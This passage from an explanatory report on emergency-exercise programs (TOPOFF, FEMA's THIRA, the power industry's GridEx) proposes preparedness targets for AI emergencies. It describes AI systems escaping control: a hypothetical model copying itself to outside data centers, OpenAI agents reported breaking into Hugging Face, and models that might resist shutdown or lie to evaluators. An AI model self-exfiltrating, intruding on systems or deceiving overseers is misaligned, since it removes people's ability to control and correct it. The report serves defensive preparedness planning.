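The definitions also produce some strange results. The center in the example found all 60 beds but missed the four-hour limit in the objective, so a literal reading requires "unable to be performed", the same rating as for a center that found no beds. Many evaluators might be inclined to choose "major challenges" instead. If staff had ignored the manual and called the two hospitals early, they might have met the target and still received "major challenges" for departing from the plan. The top two ratings differ in whether the evaluator noticed any room for improvement, so a more observant evaluator will tend to give lower ratings.

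The quality of evaluators varies a good deal. TOPOFF 4 had more than 650 of them, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009). Some agencies chose theirs so late that those evaluators had only a shortened training session the day before and no chance to study the script or the evaluation plan. Evaluators at two sites in Portland said they did not have a good grasp of what they were supposed to evaluate.

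FEMA now recommends that evaluators know the subject they are watching and receive training beforehand. It also lets one person act as both controller and evaluator when staff are short, but someone busy delivering injects will probably miss things. Hospitals have a stricter rule. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, requires someone whose only job during an exercise is to monitor performance, according to the California Hospital Association.

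FEMA does not ask two evaluators to rate the same task independently, though that would be an easy way to find out how much a rating depends on who gives it.

Ratings from different organizations are even harder to compare, because each can change the form. The *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2024) from Secure Community Network, a nonprofit that helps protect Jewish institutions, uses the same four labels but leaves out the condition about safety risks and averages the ratings into one overall score. A hospital that found beds quickly but had no ambulances could get a respectable average even if it couldn't evacuate anyone.

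The times and numbers in the evaluators' notes are therefore more useful than the ratings. "46 of 60 patients in four hours" would mean the same thing to another evaluator, and the center could compare it with next year's figure.

### The temptation to set easy targets

Organizations set their own capability targets, which is sensible up to a point, since a rural clinic can't do what a large city hospital can. But a manager who wants a good report can choose a target the staff already meet, and "achievable" is one of FEMA's criteria for an objective. It is unclear how often this happens.

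Targets can also be easy to meet without any bad intent. One of the New York objectives was to "evaluate the use of call scripts" by reception staff, and its first task was for them to read the script thoroughly. The four-hour rule was the only fixed response time in the guide. Most of the other tasks had no numerical target, so an evaluator would have had trouble failing anyone on them.

Contingency injects can also make players look better prepared than they are. Controllers use them to prompt players who miss a step, so that one forgotten phone call doesn't waste everyone else's day. But if the final report leaves out the prompt, readers will think the players remembered by themselves. The report should list every contingency inject that controllers used.

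Senior leaders review the draft report and confirm its findings, and participants then try to reach consensus on them at an after-action meeting. Leaders who have agreed to a correction are more likely to fund it, but they can press for gentler wording about their own mistakes.

The best way to avoid easy targets is probably to base them on what the emergency requires instead of on what staff can already do. If high winds will stop ambulances ten hours after the hospital asks for help, and loading and driving take six hours, the center has four hours to find beds, whether or not it is used to working that fast. FEMA encourages this by having communities base their targets on an assessment of the threats they face.

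A target for an AI emergency could be based on how fast an agent can spread. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of getting back onto the internet. A two-week target for tracing such agents might therefore be too slow, even if a company met it every time.

### Do the corrections happen?

For most of the TOPOFF series, the method did not require a plan for corrections. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that no process had tracked weaknesses, or how agencies resolved them, since the first exercise in 2000. The report on TOPOFF 3 described problems and encouraged agencies to improve. Many agencies wrote plans for their own problems, but problems shared by several agencies went unresolved because no agency had the authority to make another one act.

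FEMA created a Corrective Action Program in 2007, and TOPOFF 4, an exercise held that October, was an early test of it. Program staff sent their report to a White House committee in March 2008, and an interagency group ranked the corrections in June. The committee reviewed them in September. Its parent body, the Homeland Security Council, then approved them, and agencies received their assignments. By March 2009, 17 months after the exercise, the tracking system contained no updates on the corrections and had not produced the progress reports needed to validate them.

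The Department of Homeland Security had not released the after-action report by then, although HSEEP called for one within 60 days. That deadline was probably unrealistic for a report that so many agencies had to approve, and an official proposed extending it to 180 days.

Confusion over the color-coded threat levels, which had come up in three exercises, also remained unresolved. The Homeland Security Council had made the issue a priority but had not decided whether to put it into the new tracking system. The Inspector General quoted the exercise program's plan, which warned that people tire of exercises that "do not lead to appreciable improvements in policies, plans, or performance."

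Eleven years later, GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) found similar weaknesses in how FEMA learned from real disasters. FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29 percent of the disasters from 2017 through 2019, and it had no formal way to track corrections. GAO has since closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. In January 2022 FEMA issued guidance on which reviews to do first and how soon to finish them, and that June it launched an Issue Resolution System to track problems and what the agency does about them.

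GAO's decision to close the recommendations shows that FEMA built the system, but not that it works. GAO wrote that the system should let staff manage problems and track solutions "if fully utilized", but gave no figures for how many problems FEMA had solved. FEMA officials described the system as the official record for reviews of major declared disasters, so even if staff use it fully, it may reveal little about corrections from exercises. It might also miss an AI emergency that never qualified as a major disaster.

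Tracking corrections would not be enough if nobody paid for them. States and territories had rated themselves at the lowest level for certain capabilities, including disaster housing and cybersecurity, every year since 2013. Yet from 2013 through 2018 they spent almost 90 percent of their $8.3 billion in FEMA preparedness grants on broad areas where they were already stronger, leaving little for the weakest ones. Some of that strength may have come from the grants.

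GAO had also recommended that FEMA work out what it would take to close the country's gaps. FEMA and other agencies identified 24 gaps, and in May 2024 the White House budget office approved a strategy that set out the resources needed to close six of them. FEMA planned to cover the rest in 2025 and 2026.

No public audit since 2009 appears to have counted how many corrections from national exercises were completed. Agencies may have completed most of them, but outsiders cannot check. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress track the corrections from the current national exercise and provide money specifically for them. Such funding might have helped officials arrange the buses after Hurricane Pam.

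## Should exercises follow fixed scenarios or general capabilities?

The United States has tried both. In the mid-2000s, federal planners wrote fifteen standard disaster scenarios for everyone to rehearse, most of them terrorist attacks. After 2011 they switched to a list of general capabilities, such as evacuating people and restoring power, and let each state choose which disasters to measure itself against. Capabilities are probably the better basis for a program because they stay useful when the threat changes, but people can only practice them in a specific scenario. The current list also leaves out several things a government would have to do if an AI system escaped control.

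### The fifteen planning scenarios

The scenarios go back to HSPD-8, President Bush's December 2003 preparedness directive. The public saw them early because several states accidentally posted the confidential draft on their websites, according to AP's *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005).

The *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) were meant to be the smallest set of credible scenarios that would show the full range of what responders might have to do. The director of response and planning at the White House Homeland Security Council chaired the group that wrote them, and its members came from across the federal government, including the FBI, the Department of Agriculture and NASA.

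| Type | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Biological attacks | Anthrax, plague, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease in livestock |
| Chemical attacks | Blister agent, toxic industrial chemicals, nerve agent, exploding chlorine tank |
| Other attacks | Nuclear bomb, dirty bombs, conventional explosives, cyberattack |
| Not attacks | Pandemic influenza, major earthquake, major hurricane |

Ding's *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* points out that twelve of the fifteen scenarios are deliberate attacks. The group left out industrial accidents and the floods and storms that happen every year. It also left out accidents at nuclear power plants, partly because federal rules already required thorough emergency planning at each plant.

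Every scenario describes the event, the timeline and the planners' assumptions, then estimates deaths, damage, cost and recovery time. In the first scenario, terrorists drive a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb into the business district of a large city. There are hundreds of thousands of casualties, more than a million people flee on their own, and fallout contaminates about 3,000 square miles. The planners calculated these effects for Washington, DC, but included enough detail for other cities to adapt them.

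In the cyber scenario, attackers spend about two years taking over several hundred thousand computers. They then wear down the staff of internet companies with attacks at 2 a.m. and on holidays, before knocking out major internet services. The attacks kill nobody directly but cause hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

The scenarios became the "design basis" for the National Exercise Program, although agencies could rehearse other events. The national exercises of 2010, 2011 and 2012 covered a nuclear device, an earthquake and a cyberattack, all of which have counterparts on the list. Other agencies used the scenarios too. For example, AHRQ's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support*, a federal guide on using health call centers in emergencies, lists all fifteen in a table with their casualties and evacuations.

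The scenarios influenced grants less directly. Planners worked out what each scenario would require and looked for recurring needs, such as treating mass casualties and helping displaced people. They used these needs to set national capability targets, which officials intended to guide spending.

McHale, a senior Defense Department official, called in *Fusing Homeland Defense Competency* for a well-prepared plan for each of the fifteen scenarios, involving private companies and every level of government. Progress was slow, and the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* blamed the way federal agencies worked together. A long list of scenarios makes this problem worse because each one needs its own plan and negotiations.

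### Why share a scenario, and why not

A common scenario makes results easier to compare. If one city rehearses a plague outbreak with 500 patients and another rehearses one with 50,000, they will reach very different conclusions about how many hospital beds they need. The planners wanted to prevent this by giving everyone the same starting point.

Repeating a scenario also makes it easier to see whether anything has improved. TOPOFF 4 simulated dirty bombs again and showed that officials still had trouble with radiation forecasts, which a hurricane exercise would not have revealed.

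But everyone who plans from a shared scenario also adopts its mistakes. The computer model behind the nuclear scenario could not track people as they moved, so it assumed that nobody in the path of the fallout would evacuate or take shelter for 96 hours. The planners warned that this was not a recommendation, but a hospital that used the casualty figures would still be relying on that assumption.

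Scenarios also become outdated. The pandemic scenario projected 87,000 deaths, according to Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016), but COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. The cyber scenario has a footnote citing Wikipedia to explain what a bot is. Its attackers need two years to prepare, whereas OpenAI's agents needed only days in July 2026. The planners expected to revise the set, and the 2006 edition was already version 21.3, but agencies that have built plans and budgets around a scenario have a reason to resist changing it.

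A fixed list of scenarios also lets participants know in advance what to practice, as the briefings before TOPOFF 2 did. This would be a particular problem with an AI system that adapts to its opponents, because the system might avoid whatever responders had practiced against.

An AI program could reduce these problems by keeping the task the same and changing the scenario. For example, players might have to trace a model's copies every year, but the first warning could come from a cloud company one year and a foreign government the next. Evaluators could still compare how long the task took each year, though they would have to keep the scenarios about equally difficult.

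### Thirty-two capabilities

President Obama's 2011 directive, PPD-8, led to a new national preparedness goal built around "core capabilities." There are now 32, in five areas: preventing terrorism, protecting people and infrastructure, reducing the damage from disasters, responding, and recovering. They range from fighting fires and identifying the dead to finding people long-term housing and restoring historic buildings. Three apply in all five areas: planning, public information and warning, and operational coordination, which means getting many organizations to work under one structure.

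Planners had also used the fifteen scenarios to identify capabilities, so the change was mainly in who chose the disasters. Under the new system, each community describes its own worst plausible emergencies and uses them to decide how much of each capability it needs. The Strategic National Risk Assessment (DHS, 2015), a separate study, examines which threats matter most at the national level.

Building general capabilities suits a large country better than a single list of scenarios, because a state on the Gulf Coast can plan around a hurricane while one in the Midwest plans around an earthquake. A capability can also help in an emergency nobody predicted. An operations center that can run around the clock for three weeks would be useful in a flood, a pandemic or a cyberattack.

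The drawback of focusing on general capabilities is that the same capability involves different work in different emergencies. Evacuating people from a chlorine leak takes minutes and depends on the wind, while evacuating them before a hurricane takes days and depends on buses, so a city that is good at one may be bad at the other. Planners therefore still need scenarios, but they can choose them to test a particular capability, as HSEEP recommends.

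### From a hazard to a number

Communities set their targets through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). FEMA requires it from states, territories, tribes and large urban areas that take part in certain grant programs. FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* describes three steps. The chlorine leak can illustrate them, although a real THIRA would usually cover a much larger area. The numbers in the example are invented.

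First, the community lists the threats and hazards that could affect it. Here, one of them is a chlorine leak from a tank car.

Second, it describes the circumstances and estimates the impacts. The leak happens on a school day, with the wind blowing toward the town. It affects 6,000 people, 900 of whom speak little English. These details matter because if the leak happened at 3 a.m., most people would be asleep and the school would be empty.

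Third, the community sets its targets by filling in blanks in FEMA's standard wording. The target for public warnings might be to get reliable, useful information to all 6,000 people, including the 900, within 15 minutes. The community bases each target on the hazard that would strain that capability most. It might use the chlorine leak for warnings and a hurricane for shelters.

The targets' standard wording lets FEMA add up and compare answers from communities that face different dangers. FEMA's *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* contains 39 such targets for the 32 capabilities. One of the two for transportation begins, "Within (#) (time) notice of an incident, complete the evacuation of (#) people." Before Katrina, planners in New Orleans could have filled in the blanks with 50 hours and the 100,000 residents without transportation, then asked whether 600 buses could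 move them.

A community then uses a Stakeholder Preparedness Review to compare its current capabilities with its targets. It reports what it has gained or lost over the past year and whether each gap is in planning, organization, equipment, training or exercises. Communities complete this review every year but repeat the full THIRA only every three years.

Exercises can supply evidence for the review. If the county's last warning took 41 minutes, it can't honestly report that it meets a 15-minute target. But FEMA does not require communities to base their answers on exercises. One of the nine yes-or-no questions about planning that it planned to ask them in 2020 was whether they used their THIRA targets to evaluate exercises.

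FEMA does something similar for the whole country. It published the method for a national THIRA in 2019, partly to meet a 2018 legal requirement, according to WaterISAC's *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* (2019). The *2022 National Preparedness Report* (2022), part of an annual FEMA series, included the first national review of capabilities.

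The local data varies in quality. Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, heard from 259 people, including federal, state and local officials. FEMA staff said many communities submitted solid data, but a significant proportion guessed or even manipulated theirs. States in the sample spent an average of more than 2,000 hours a year on the THIRA and a related assessment of natural hazards. State and local officials frequently said they used the THIRA only to get grants, though respondents to a separate survey reported using it widely for planning and exercises.

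Barnosky and colleagues also found that neither assessment was designed to anticipate events unlike those of the past. This is a serious limitation for AI, but the method could still be useful if someone supplied a scenario for such an event.

### A THIRA target for AI

The scenario should be severe enough to need the government but not so severe that nothing would help. This means a bounded loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. They plotted 12 scenarios from the research literature by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop, so planners would have several to choose from.

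In this example, a model under test copies itself out of a developer's data center on a holiday weekend. Copies are running on rented servers in four other data centers and breaking into more. The developer knows a large amount of data has left its network but not where it went.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats control of AI systems inside a company as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the systems are doing in time to prevent serious harm. An exercise planner can therefore start from the moment when serious harm becomes hard to avoid and work backward.

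Every number in this table is illustrative, and none is an estimate of what a real model could do.

| Part of the assessment | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A model copies itself to servers outside its developer's control |
| Starting point | Copies running in 4 data centers |
| Spread | The number of data centers with a copy doubles every 12 hours |
| Warning | The developer alerts the government 6 hours after the copies start running |
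| Impacts in FEMA's standard terms | 9 states affected, 35 partner organizations involved, 200,000 customers without communications |
| Impacts FEMA has no terms for | 200 data centers to check, run by 25 companies |
| Limit | Responders can isolate 32 data centers at once without cutting off hospitals and other essential services |
| Time needed to isolate them | 12 hours, including getting permission |

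Going from 4 data centers to 32 takes three doublings, or 36 hours. Responders need the last 12 of those hours to isolate the data centers, and the first 6 have gone before the government hears anything. That leaves 18 hours. In FEMA's style, the target would be:

*Within 18 hours of a developer's warning, determine whether copies of the model are running outside its control in 200 data centers run by 25 companies.*

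The government would then compare the target with what it can do now. Suppose it could check only 50 of the data centers in 18 hours, because it has emergency contacts at just six of the companies. The gap is 150 data centers, and finding contacts at the other 19 companies would close at least part of it. This is much more useful to know than that the government is "unprepared for AI."

The 18 hours depend heavily on how fast the copies spread. If the number of data centers doubled every 24 hours, the government would have 54 hours. If it doubled every 6 hours, the government would have none, because the copies would reach the limit in 18 hours, which is how long the warning and isolation take. Nobody knows which speed is realistic, so the target is only approximate.

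The calculation is still useful because it shows what would give investigators more time. In the fastest case, cutting the isolation time from 12 hours to 4 would give them 8 more hours. An earlier warning would also help. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency, which might shorten the 6 hours. It also recommends placing government auditors inside AI companies, who might confirm a warning faster than an outsider could. Another option is to isolate suspicious data centers before anyone has confirmed the copies, but false alarms would then be expensive.

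Organizers could test the target without a dangerous model. With the companies' permission, they could hide harmless programs in a few data centers and time how long players took to find them. In some exercises they should hide nothing, because establishing that there are no copies is harder than finding one, and officials need practice deciding when they have looked hard enough.

An 18-hour target would be demanding, given that OpenAI took eight days after the last break-in at Hugging Face to connect the intrusion to its own agents.

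### What transfers to AI

Some of the core capabilities would work in an AI emergency with little change. The target for operational coordination covers "a potential or actual incident", so officials could start organizing before they were sure that a model had escaped. The targets for restoring power, water and communications apply regardless of what caused the outage.

Public information would transfer too, but the messages would be harder to write. After a chlorine leak, officials can tell people to go indoors and close the windows. There is no equally simple advice about an escaped AI model, so agencies would need to decide in advance what they wanted the public to do.

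The standard target for cybersecurity, which sounds like the closest match, measures how often the appropriate authorities review and update cyber plans for critical infrastructure facilities. A state could meet it without being able to remove an intruder from a computer. The target also covers only facilities that a government manages or regulates, which might exclude many of the data centers in the example.

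The target for forensics and attribution starts with "a suspected terrorist attack" and measures how quickly a community can contact counterterrorism investigators and assign people to help them. A procedure that began by assuming terrorism might have misled the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency.

Three other functions don't fit anywhere on the list.

One capability that responders would need is assessing a model's behavior. They would want to know what an escaped model was trying to do, whether it would resist a shutdown, and whether it was hiding anything. FEMA has a capability called situational assessment, but its target measures how quickly officials pass on what they know and doesn't cover the technical work of finding these things out. That work may be very difficult. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, a model appears helpful in tests, but its evaluators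 don't believe they could tell if it were lying.

Another is locating computing hardware. Investigators could search much faster if they already knew which data centers had the chips to run a copy and whom to call at each one. A THIRA target can include a number of power customers because utilities keep records of them. Nothing on the list calls for a government to keep a similar record of large AI computing sites.

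The last is ordering a shutdown. The nearest capability, interdiction and disruption, covers stopping suspects and contraband. A THIRA could set a target for how fast officials carry out a shutdown order, but someone would first need the legal authority to give it. Responsibility is unclear inside companies as well. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI developers' published safety frameworks and related regulations, and found that they described a power to pause or restrict AI systems without naming who held it. Companies may have settled this privately, but a government planner writing an exercise script would not know who at the company should take the government's call.

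### Does AI need its own category?

An emergency manager might object to a separate exercise program for AI crises. "All-hazards" systems exist because most disasters create similar needs, so a community should not build a separate program for each one. The fifteen National Planning Scenarios also show the risk of planning around special categories. Officials chose them in the years after September 11, and most were attacks, but the deadliest American disasters of the following two decades were a pandemic and a hurricane.

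This is a good argument for dealing with the consequences of an AI emergency, but a much weaker one for stopping it. Stopping it can require tracking down copies of an AI model, and the response to a hurricane involves no similar task. The planners of the fifteen scenarios made a similar exception for nuclear plants, which they left to their own program. One of their reasons was that a plan for a reactor accident can't easily be adapted to other kinds of facilities. A plan for tracing AI models would probably also be hard to adapt to other emergencies.

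A reasonable compromise would be to keep the 32 capabilities for the consequences and add a few targets for the missing functions. FEMA introduced new standard targets for preventing terrorism, protecting infrastructure and reducing disaster damage in 2019, so adding some for AI would not require a new system.

Those targets would have to be national. A state can estimate how many of its residents would lose power, but fifty states each planning their own search for a model's copies would mostly interfere with one another. The national THIRA is a better place to set the targets, since it covers the most catastrophic threats to the whole country. States would still need to plan for power outages.

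A national target would also have to include companies, whose preparedness the current system barely measures. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024) does not assess how prepared the owners and operators of critical infrastructure are. A review that also left them out would miss most of the country's ability to trace a model.

Wasil and colleagues had complained that FEMA's National Preparedness Report left out AI. The 2024 edition discussed AI, but mainly as something that lets adversaries "strike harder and with less warning." A state that followed this approach would prepare for hackers using AI and might never consider an AI system that nobody was directing.

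A harder objection is that nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. Analysts usually estimate such a risk by breaking the event into steps, estimating the probability of each, and combining them. Carlucci and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for loss of control because researchers have no established way to break it into steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

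The THIRA can cope with this better than many methods because communities use it to identify the plausible events that would strain them most, without having to estimate probabilities. The National Planning Scenarios set a precedent by including attacks even though, as the document stated, intelligence agencies had no credible, specific information that anyone was planning them. Wasil and colleagues argue that a plausible AI threat to national security is likewise worth preparing for even when experts disagree about it.

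But plausibility alone isn't enough to decide how much to spend. Without a probability, it is hard to say whether a state's next million dollars should go to tracing AI models or to flood shelters. For now, it is probably best to start with capabilities that would help in small incidents. A list of emergency contacts at AI and cloud companies costs little, and it would have been useful in July 2026 even if no catastrophe ever follows.

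Federal policy is moving toward quantifying risks. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of PPD-8 and other preparedness policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach" (White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025)). The order also called for a National Risk Register that would quantify risks to infrastructure and inform federal budgets, but it did not itself abolish the core capabilities. It set a 90-day deadline for the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which came out in June 2026. According to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), the strategy shifts the focus from preparing for every possible threat to preparing for the most significant ones.

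The register could help AI preparedness if officials decide that loss of control is one of the most significant risks. It could also hurt, because a risk without a credible estimate is easy to leave off a register meant to quantify risks. Under the order, the register covers "natural and malign risks." An accidental loss of control is neither, so whoever compiles the register will have to decide whether to include it.

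## How does the power industry run its own exercise, GridEx?

Every two years, power companies in the United States and Canada practice responding to a coordinated attack on the electric grid in an exercise called GridEx. The industry writes the scenario, plays it and reports on the results, whereas FEMA's system barely measures how prepared companies are. Companies get good practice at working together, but outsiders learn little about how any one company performed, and nobody has to carry out the recommendations.

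### Who runs it

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit that writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. Congress authorized mandatory standards in 2005, and NERC, supervised by federal regulators, can now fine American companies that break them.

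NERC runs GridEx through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects reports of threats from power companies and warns other companies. The center is separate from NERC's enforcement staff, so a company can describe a weakness to the center without reporting itself for a violation.

GridEx began in November 2011. According to Security Magazine's *GridEx*, it started as a tabletop exercise to improve coordination between the industry and government during cyber incidents. Later rounds added physical attacks. The power industry had held eight rounds by the time FEMA opened NLE 2026, its own exercise on cyberattacks against infrastructure.

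### One scenario, hundreds of versions

The first part of GridEx, called distributed play, is a two-day simulation that does not interrupt the real power supply. E-ISAC writes a common scenario, and each company adapts it to its own equipment and plans. If the scenario includes an attack on a transformer station, a utility's planner might choose a real station, work out which neighborhoods would lose power, and write the alarms and phone calls that staff will receive.

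The planners also have to coordinate, because losing a station in one company's territory can overload lines in another's. Much of this work falls to reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across large regions. One of them, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

The November 2025 round took months of preparation, according to slides from PJM (2025). By the end of June, each company had to decide whether its staff would play on a simulator or around a table, list its planners and trainers, and write one to three injects. In October, PJM walked the owners of power lines and power plants through the scenario. It tested the phones on November 3 and the notification system on November 10. Play ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on November 18 and 19.

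This preparation keeps a wrong phone number from spoiling the exercise for dozens of companies, but it makes the exercise easier than a real attack, because staff know the date and someone has just checked the phones. A daytime exercise also reveals little about whether the night shift could reach the right people at 2 a.m.

Companies have some reason to take part even though they don't have to. PJM's *2025 Grid Exercise VIII* (2025) promised participants continuing-education hours, which grid operators need to keep their professional certification.

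### The executives' day

The second part, which NERC added in 2013, is a tabletop exercise for utility chief executives and senior government officials. They discuss how to handle a crisis too large for any company to manage alone, including who should get power back first and what the government could order companies to do.

Since 2015, US law has allowed the president to declare a "grid security emergency." The secretary of energy can then order grid operators to take emergency measures. An order might require a utility to keep a military base supplied while a nearby town loses power. It helps if government officials and utility executives have argued about such an order before an attack, because the officials know what they want to protect and the executives know what the equipment can do.

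Many of the executives also sit on the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which the industry deals with the federal government in a crisis. The tabletop therefore brings together people who would have to work together in a real emergency, which the Hurricane Pam exercise failed to do.

### Eight rounds

The table combines NERC's public reports with news accounts. It gives only one or a few of the main findings from each round.

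| Year | Organizations | Main findings and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | At least 75 | Clearer guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks |
| 2013 | More than 230 | Closer coordination with police after physical attacks |
| 2015 | About 360 | A way for companies to lend one another cybersecurity staff |
| 2017 | About 450 | Communications that still work when ordinary networks fail |
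| 2019 | More than 500 | Backup communications, and coordination with gas companies |
| 2021 | About 290 | Backup communications |
| 2023 | 252 | Backup communications, long disruptions to energy markets, coordination with government |
| 2025 | More than 370 | Drones, power for military sites, contact between grid operators and the industry council |

The pandemic probably explains much of the drop in 2021. But the number of organizations fell again in 2023, to its lowest since 2013, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*. More individuals took part that year, so each organization sent more people on average.

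E-ISAC responded by making the exercise easier to join. GridEx manager Jesse Sythe said on ArmorText's podcast *How Grid Exercises Shape Real-World Resilience* that some companies have 20 people planning their part, while at a small utility one person may have to do it all. For 2025, E-ISAC offered smaller packages, which companies could also use after the main event. The number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part rose by 70 percent, according to MRO (2025), one of the regional bodies that help NERC enforce its standards.

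NRECA, the trade association for electric cooperatives (utilities owned by their customers), also broadcast a five-hour tabletop exercise set at a fictional utility, Uncanny Valley REA. The webinar attracted another 140 people from cooperatives, and 86 stayed to discuss it, according to NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill*. This is a cheap way to show a small utility what an exercise involves, but viewers don't test their own utility's plan.

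### Drones over the switchyard

The 2025 scenario was set in a fictional country during a heat wave and an international sporting event. The organizers had the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics in mind, according to Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day*. Air conditioning and visitors had already pushed demand close to the limit when a hostile state attacked the grid with drones, gunfire and vandalism.

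In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard that connects a nuclear plant to the grid. Participants had trouble working out what they could legally do. Government agencies had given different guidance on which detection equipment companies may use, and aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brought one down could face penalties. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that companies can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late."

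NERC published its report on March 2, 2026, a little over three months after the exercise and far sooner than DHS managed with TOPOFF 4. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces three of the recommendations:

- US and Canadian military bases should work with power companies to develop a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity the bases need.
- Reliability coordinators and the industry council should improve their procedures for staying in contact during a large emergency.
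- The two federal governments should identify anti-drone technology that companies can legally use, and explain what help they would provide.

In December 2025, before the report came out, Congress gave state and local police more power to stop dangerous drones. That helps a utility if officers can reach a substation in time, but the main trade association for investor-owned utilities was still seeking permission for companies to stop drones themselves.

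The drone findings also show a risk of letting an industry run its own exercise. Companies wanted more legal power, and their exercise produced a recommendation that could help them get it. They may well need that power, but two of the three recommendations are for governments or the military to act on, and only one is for the industry.

### Did anyone fix the communications?

Backup communications are a good test of whether the industry follows up on GridEx's lessons, because they have come up in every round since 2017. Companies restoring a grid have to talk to one another constantly, but a long blackout can disable the telephone and data networks they normally use.

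After the 2023 exercise, the executives recommended looking at ways to keep voice and data connections working. According to Daily Energy Insider, they met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, which some companies had already started to carry out. Manny Cancel, then the head of E-ISAC, said that lessons are useless "if we don't put them into practice." His staff were writing an action plan, though some of the work needed funding.

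The organizers returned to the subject in 2025, when backup communications were among the exercise's objectives, according to SANS's *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. FEMA's improvement plan template doesn't include this kind of retest. After the exercise, NERC again recommended better communication, this time between reliability coordinators and the industry council.

This could mean that companies now have the equipment and need better procedures for using it, which would be progress, or that the problem is much the same as in 2017. Figures such as how many reliability coordinators reached the council over a backup channel, and how long each took, would show which is right, but NERC does not appear to publish a list of which recommendations are complete.

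Other recommendations have clearer results. After the 2015 round, companies set up a program to lend one another cybersecurity experts in an emergency. E-ISAC's chief told SecurityWeek that earlier reports had also called for more small utilities and Canadian organizations to take part. More of both took part in 2025.

The industry or E-ISAC could do both of those things alone. Backup communications also depend on telephone companies and government agencies, and solving the drone problem depends on Congress and aviation regulators. GridEx therefore seems to have the same limitation as TOPOFF, whose organizers could change the exercise but not the law. These few cases aren't proof, but the members of an AI exercise would probably also find it easiest to fix whatever they control themselves.

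### The tests that companies can't skip

GridEx is voluntary, but a NERC standard, CIP-008, requires companies to test each of their plans for responding to cyber incidents at least once every 15 months. They must then record any lessons and update the plan within 90 days. The standard applies to the computer systems that matter most to the grid, and companies that don't comply can be fined.

A company can meet this requirement by taking part in GridEx, but it can also hold a tabletop exercise or a "paper drill," or count its response to a real incident. Auditors check whether the company held the test and kept the records. The standard sets no deadline for staff to find an intruder, so a company can respond slowly and still comply.

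Companies therefore have to take the CIP-008 test, which can be easy, while GridEx is harder but voluntary. NERC can penalize a company for skipping the CIP-008 test, but not for ignoring a GridEx recommendation. It could turn a recommendation into a mandatory standard, though drafting and approving one can take years.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the model

GridEx's main advantage is that the people who operate the grid also plan the exercise. Staff at each of several hundred companies can write a realistic failure for their own company, which a FEMA planner in Washington could not do for all of them. The industry also pays for NERC, so the exercise depends less on federal budgets than FEMA's programs do. A government shutdown ended days before the 2025 round, and RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII* reports that participants said it had not affected them.

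NERC's reports are also fairly candid about problems the companies share, such as being legally unable to stop a drone from attacking their equipment. Candor is easier because NERC doesn't publish results for individual companies, but this also means customers and state regulators can't tell whether their own utility did badly or has improved since the last round.

Companies also judge their own performance. A planner who wrote an inject might then decide whether colleagues handled it well, and might have to work with them the next day. And 370 organizations took part, but the United States alone has about 3,000 electric utilities, most of them small. The utilities that stay away may include some of the least prepared.

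### Could AI companies do the same?

Three conditions helped make GridEx possible, and frontier AI developers share them only in part.

The first is a common regulator. NERC doesn't require anyone to take part, but it gives GridEx a permanent staff, a budget, and a list of organizations to invite. Frontier developers have no equivalent. They could pay for an exercise office themselves, but a company that disliked the findings could stop paying.

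Power companies also depend on one another physically, since a failure at one can spread to its neighbors within minutes. Each therefore has a selfish reason to help the others prepare. Many also serve separate territories and don't compete for customers. AI developers, by contrast, compete intensely, and if one company's models go down, its rivals may gain customers.

But one company's AI can still harm another company, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. AI developers may depend less on one another than on the cloud and hosting companies that an escaped agent would reach first. An AI version of GridEx should probably include those companies from the beginning, much as the power industry has brought in gas and telecommunications companies.

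The last condition is an existing center for sharing information. The power industry's center was about 12 years old when GridEx began, so companies already knew whom to call and had some reason to trust the staff. The AI industry has the beginnings of such a center in the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which announced an agreement in 2025 for its members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum could start with a test like PJM's phone test, which would be inexpensive and would show whether each company can reach the others' emergency staff.

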